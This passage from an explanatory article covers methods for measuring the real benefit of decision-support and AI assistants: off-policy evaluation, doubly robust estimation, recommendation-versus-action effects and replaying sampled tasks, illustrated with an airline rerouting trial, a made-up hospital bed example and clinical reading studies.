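The tool measured potential savings against each flight's current plan, but controllers often shorten routes without it. McNally examined 11,746 flights, across all airlines, for which the tool had found a shorter route. Few of these flights could have benefited from the trial, yet in normal operations they saved 36,285 of the 115,018 potential minutes, or about 30 per cent. Counting all the potential savings as a benefit of the tool would therefore overstate its effect.

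The achieved savings have a similar weakness. Researchers generally credited the tool when a controller shortened a route within 30 minutes of a dispatcher accepting a proposal. On one test day, a coordinator accepted similar proposals for four flights, but no dispatcher was available to send them. A controller gave one of the flights almost the same route anyway, saving 7.6 minutes. In the first three months, McNally and colleagues had guarded against this by crediting the tool only if staff also commented that they had requested the change. Under that stricter rule, they confirmed 11 reroutes that saved a total of 78 minutes.

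Comparing days avoids having to attribute individual reroutes. McNally's talk covers 34 days of severe weather. On the 16 days when staff evaluated more than a fifth of the potential savings, the airline's flights achieved 25 per cent of those savings, compared with 15 per cent on the other 18 days. The difference amounts to about 586 minutes.

However, staff chose when to use the tool. Potential savings averaged 440 minutes a day on days when they used it little and 366 on days when they used it more, so the weather was probably worse on the low-use days. Worse weather could have kept staff from using the tool and also made controllers less willing to shorten routes. The comparison makes a benefit plausible, but deciding at random each morning whether to use the tool would have given much better evidence.

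### Reweighting the logs

Records can support a stronger estimate if what operators saw was partly random. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes companies using it to compare recommendation systems before showing them to customers.

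In this made-up example, Millbrook's software randomly decides whether to show its suggestion. It shows 80 per cent of suggestions for routine patients and 20 per cent for complex ones, such as those who need isolation.

| Patients | Suggestion | Number | In a suitable bed within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Shown | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Routine | Hidden | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Complex | Shown | 20 | 10 (50%) |
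| Complex | Hidden | 80 | 32 (40%) |

Of the 100 patients with a visible suggestion, 82 reached a bed in time, compared with 50 of the 100 without one. The apparent benefit of 32 percentage points arises mostly because the software showed more suggestions for routine patients. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving more weight to cases that the old rule rarely produced:

estimated value = (1/N) × sum over i of [new(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ÷ old(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] × Rᵢ

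N is the number of records, Xᵢ is the information the software had about patient i, Aᵢ is whether it showed or hid the suggestion, and Rᵢ is the outcome, 1 for a bed within four hours and 0 otherwise. "New" and "old" are the probabilities of that action under the new and old rules. If the new rule is to show every suggestion, each routine patient whose suggestion was shown gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, each complex patient whose suggestion was shown gets 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and patients whose suggestions were hidden get 0.

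value of always showing = (72 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) ÷ 200 = 70%

value of never showing = (18 × 5 + 32 × 1.25) ÷ 200 = 65%

The true benefit is therefore 5 points. Millbrook can also use the same log to test a rule it has never used, such as showing suggestions only for complex patients. The estimate for that rule is (18 × 5 + 10 × 5) ÷ 200 = 70 per cent, which matches the result of showing all suggestions but with half the interruptions.

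Large weights make the estimate unstable. If one more complex patient with a visible suggestion had reached a bed in time, the estimate for always showing would have risen by 2.5 points. The doubly robust method reduces this problem by starting from a prediction for every patient and using the records to correct it:

estimated value = (1/N) × sum over i of {r̂(Xᵢ, new) + [new(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ÷ old(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] × [Rᵢ − r̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)]}

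where r̂(Xᵢ, new) is the predicted outcome under the new rule and r̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ) is the prediction for what the software actually did. Suppose a model predicts that, with suggestions visible, 80 per cent of routine patients and 40 per cent of complex ones will reach a bed in time, an average of 60 per cent. Among patients with visible suggestions, 72 routine patients did so instead of the predicted 64, and 10 complex ones instead of 8. The correction is (8 × 1.25 + 2 × 5) ÷ 200 = 10 points, which brings the estimate back to 70 per cent. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, show that this method is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are accurate.

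### Why ordinary logs are not enough

Both methods require the old rule to have had some chance of taking every action that the new rule might take. If Millbrook's software always shows a suggestion for complex patients, the log contains no complex patient without one, and weighting can't supply the missing cases. Most planning assistants likewise always give the same advice for the same facts.

Each time the software chooses an option at random, the hospital should also record the probability of that option. Otherwise an evaluator has to estimate it afterwards, as happened in a small pilot of AI health coaching. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes fitting a model to estimate how likely the system had been to choose each tool and style. For the choice of tool, those estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average. An error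 of that size could turn a true probability of 0.20 into 0.36, and the correct weight of 5 into 2.8.

Randomising evenly among all options would be wasteful. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 items in which the new rule would pick from the ten best. When the old rule had picked from the ten items that imperfect predictions ranked highest, 1,000 records gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records of completely random choices. But such a narrow rule leaves no records of good options outside its ten. Millbrook could vary its advice among a few safe, sensible beds, or vary whether managers see the advice.

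Reweighting also can't correct for interference between patients, so in a full hospital the software would have to randomize whole shifts or longer blocks of time.

### Showing a suggestion or carrying it out

In the Millbrook example, the action under evaluation was showing a suggestion. An analyst could easily evaluate the wrong action by estimating what would happen if every patient went to the suggested bed. That estimate would be for the value of an assistant that makes the decisions itself.

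*Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) analyses situations in which an organisation controls a recommendation but not the decision that follows. As before, the benefit depends on how often decisions change and how much each change improves the outcome. Suppose 70 per cent of complex patients reach a bed in time when the manager chooses the suggested bed, and 30 per cent when the manager chooses another. Suppose also that managers choose the suggested bed for a quarter of these patients without seeing the suggestion, and for half of them when they see it.

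without the suggestion: (0.25 × 70%) + (0.75 × 30%) = 40%

with the suggestion: (0.50 × 70%) + (0.50 × 30%) = 50%

Showing managers the suggestion adds 10 points, while carrying it out for every patient would add 30. An evaluator who reported 30 would be describing the gain if managers always followed the suggestion.

The larger figure is also harder to establish, because estimating it requires assuming that a manager's choice of bed depends only on facts in the records. If managers reject a suggestion when they hear that a ward is short of nurses, the suggested beds they choose will look better than the ones they avoided. Randomising whether managers see the suggestion measures the 10 points directly, without that assumption.

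Separating the two parts can still help when the software has shown every suggestion. Millbrook would then know the 50 per cent but not the 40. If it trusts the 70 and 30 per cent figures, the only missing number is how often managers would have chosen the suggested bed unprompted. If they would have done so at most half the time, the unaided result is between 30 and 50 per cent, and the benefit is between zero and 20 points. Running the software in silent mode before launch would supply the missing number.

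Zhou's method also assumes that people will respond to future recommendations as they did to past ones, so it is best suited to small changes to an existing system. That assumption can fail as people get used to the recommendations.

### Replaying a sample of tasks

After adoption, when people and AI do every task together, nobody sees how well the person or the AI would have done alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes redoing a random sample of tasks with the person alone and with the AI alone, choosing each task with a known probability.

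Every task receives a score, whether or not anyone replays it:

score = T − m − (R ÷ q) × (Y − m)

T is the outcome that the person and the AI achieved together. Y is the outcome of the alternative (the baseline), and m is a prediction of Y. R is 1 if someone replays the task and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability of a replay. As in the doubly robust method, every task gets a prediction, and replayed tasks also get a weighted correction because their actual baseline outcome is known.

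Suppose the team's outcome is 0.9, the predicted baseline is 0.6, the true baseline is 0.7 and the replay probability is 0.2.

without a replay: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

with a replay: 0.9 − 0.6 − (1 ÷ 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.6) = −0.2

average: (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × −0.2) = 0.2

The weighted average of the two scores equals the true gain, 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, although neither score does. A single score therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the gain on its own task. With a worse prediction of 0.3, the two scores would be 0.6 and −1.4, and their weighted average would still be 0.2. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, so the evaluator needs more tasks, but they don't bias it.

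Khosravi and Huo recommend keeping the combination of person and AI only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They applied this test to two existing studies in which clinicians had judged the same cases with and without AI. Each reading is one clinician's probability of disease in one case, scored as 1 minus the squared error. A probability of 80 per cent therefore scores 0.96 if the disease is present and 0.36 if it is absent.

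| Setting | Readings | Assisted minus clinician alone | Assisted minus model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-rays, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-rays, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-rays, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
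| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

Across all six settings and 8,723 readings, assisted clinicians scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the model alone. The gain over unaided clinicians could be due to chance in the two X-ray settings with patient history. The gap between assisted clinicians and the model is more than twice its standard error in every setting except melanoma with plain AI support, where it is slightly less than twice.

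The clinicians were therefore losing some of the models' accuracy, which would not show up if they were compared only with unaided clinicians. But these were reading studies, in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once, so they may have remembered it.

A coding benchmark gives the opposite result. People and an AI agent working together solved 31.11 per cent of the tasks, people alone 18.89 per cent, and the agent alone 0.67 per cent. The benchmark was designed for collaboration, which may explain why the agent did badly by itself. Its results include only overall rates, so Khosravi and Huo could not compare the three arrangements task by task.

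### Choosing which tasks to replay

Replays can be expensive because an experienced person has to do the work again. Khosravi and Huo's rule, TEAM-DESIGN, starts with a small pilot in which every task goes through all three arrangements. It then replays tasks more often where the pilot's predictions were poor and less often where a replay costs more. Within one comparison, a task's chance of being replayed doubles if its expected squared error is four times as large and halves if its replay costs four times as much, subject to upper and lower limits.

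The rule also shifts replays towards whichever comparison is harder to settle:

difficulty = variance of the estimated gain ÷ (gain − gain required)²

If the variances are equal and no minimum gain is required, a team that beats the person by 0.08 and the AI by 0.01 needs 64 times as many tasks for the comparison with the AI as for the comparison with the person. The standard alternative, Neyman allocation, depends on variability and cost but not on how close each gain is to the minimum. Khosravi and Huo compared the methods on simulated tasks in which the team was better than both the person and the AI. The table shows how often each method reached that conclusion.

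| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| One harder, human replays cost five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

TEAM-DESIGN did worse when the comparisons were about equally hard, because it shifted replays in response to random differences in the pilot. A larger pilot narrowed the gap. An evaluator could therefore use standard sampling unless one comparison is clearly harder in the pilot.

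Careful sampling can't make up for having too few cases. In a test based on the real X-ray data, Khosravi and Huo shifted the average scores so that the team beat the AI by only 0.01. With a fifth of the full replay budget, their method had a typical error of 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for Neyman allocation, but that error was still as large as the gain. Even when every case was replayed, only 9 per cent of runs established that the team beat both alternatives.

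Replays suit radiology and coding because evaluators can score an answer that nobody acted on, by comparing a diagnosis with the known result or running tests on code. But if a second Millbrook manager replays a decision and chooses bed 15 instead of bed 12, nobody learns how soon the patient would have reached bed 15. The hospital would have to simulate that outcome, which again requires assumptions about cleaning, staffing and other patients.

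Replays could still help Millbrook estimate how many decisions the assistant changes. The second manager should see the information available at the time, but not the assistant's suggestion, the first manager's choice or the result. Two managers often disagree even without the assistant, so the hospital should also replay some unaided decisions. If the second manager disagrees with 25 per cent of assisted decisions and 15 per cent of similar unaided ones, the 10-point difference is a rough guide to the assistant's influence.

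### Asking operators what they would have done

Asking managers after each accepted suggestion which bed they would otherwise have chosen would take much less work, but they can't easily set aside a suggestion they have seen, and a good one may seem obvious afterwards. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI had saved them, and the choice a bed manager would have made without the suggestion is even harder to observe.

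Small errors of memory can also distort the total badly. Suppose the assistant changed 10 of 100 decisions. If managers forget three of those changes and wrongly say that the assistant changed nine of the other 90 decisions, they will report 16 changed decisions instead of 10. Nine of those 16 reports would be false, even though the managers were right about 88 of the 100 decisions.

In the weather-route trial, American Airlines staff rated how useful the tool had been in finding a better route after they accepted one. Of 54 ratings, 39 were "very useful", 15 were "moderately useful" and none were "not useful". Yet McNally and colleagues could confirm only 11 reroutes from the 71 proposals accepted in that period. The ratings may have been fair judgements of the routes on the screen, but most of those routes did not lead to confirmed savings.

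One user wrote that a request prompted by the tool had "probably saved 40-45 min" of detours for later flights. That is more than half of the 78 minutes the researchers confirmed for the whole period, and nobody can tell whether controllers would have lifted the detour anyway. In another comment, a user recorded that a saving had shrunk from 2.9 minutes to 1.2 by the time the aircraft changed course. The second comment is much better evidence because the user could read both numbers from the screen.

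Millbrook should test managers' recollections before relying on them. For a random sample of patients, managers could record their choice before seeing the assistant's suggestion, and a week later say what they think they would have chosen without it. If the two answers often differ, the hospital shouldn't use recollections to estimate how many decisions the assistant changed.
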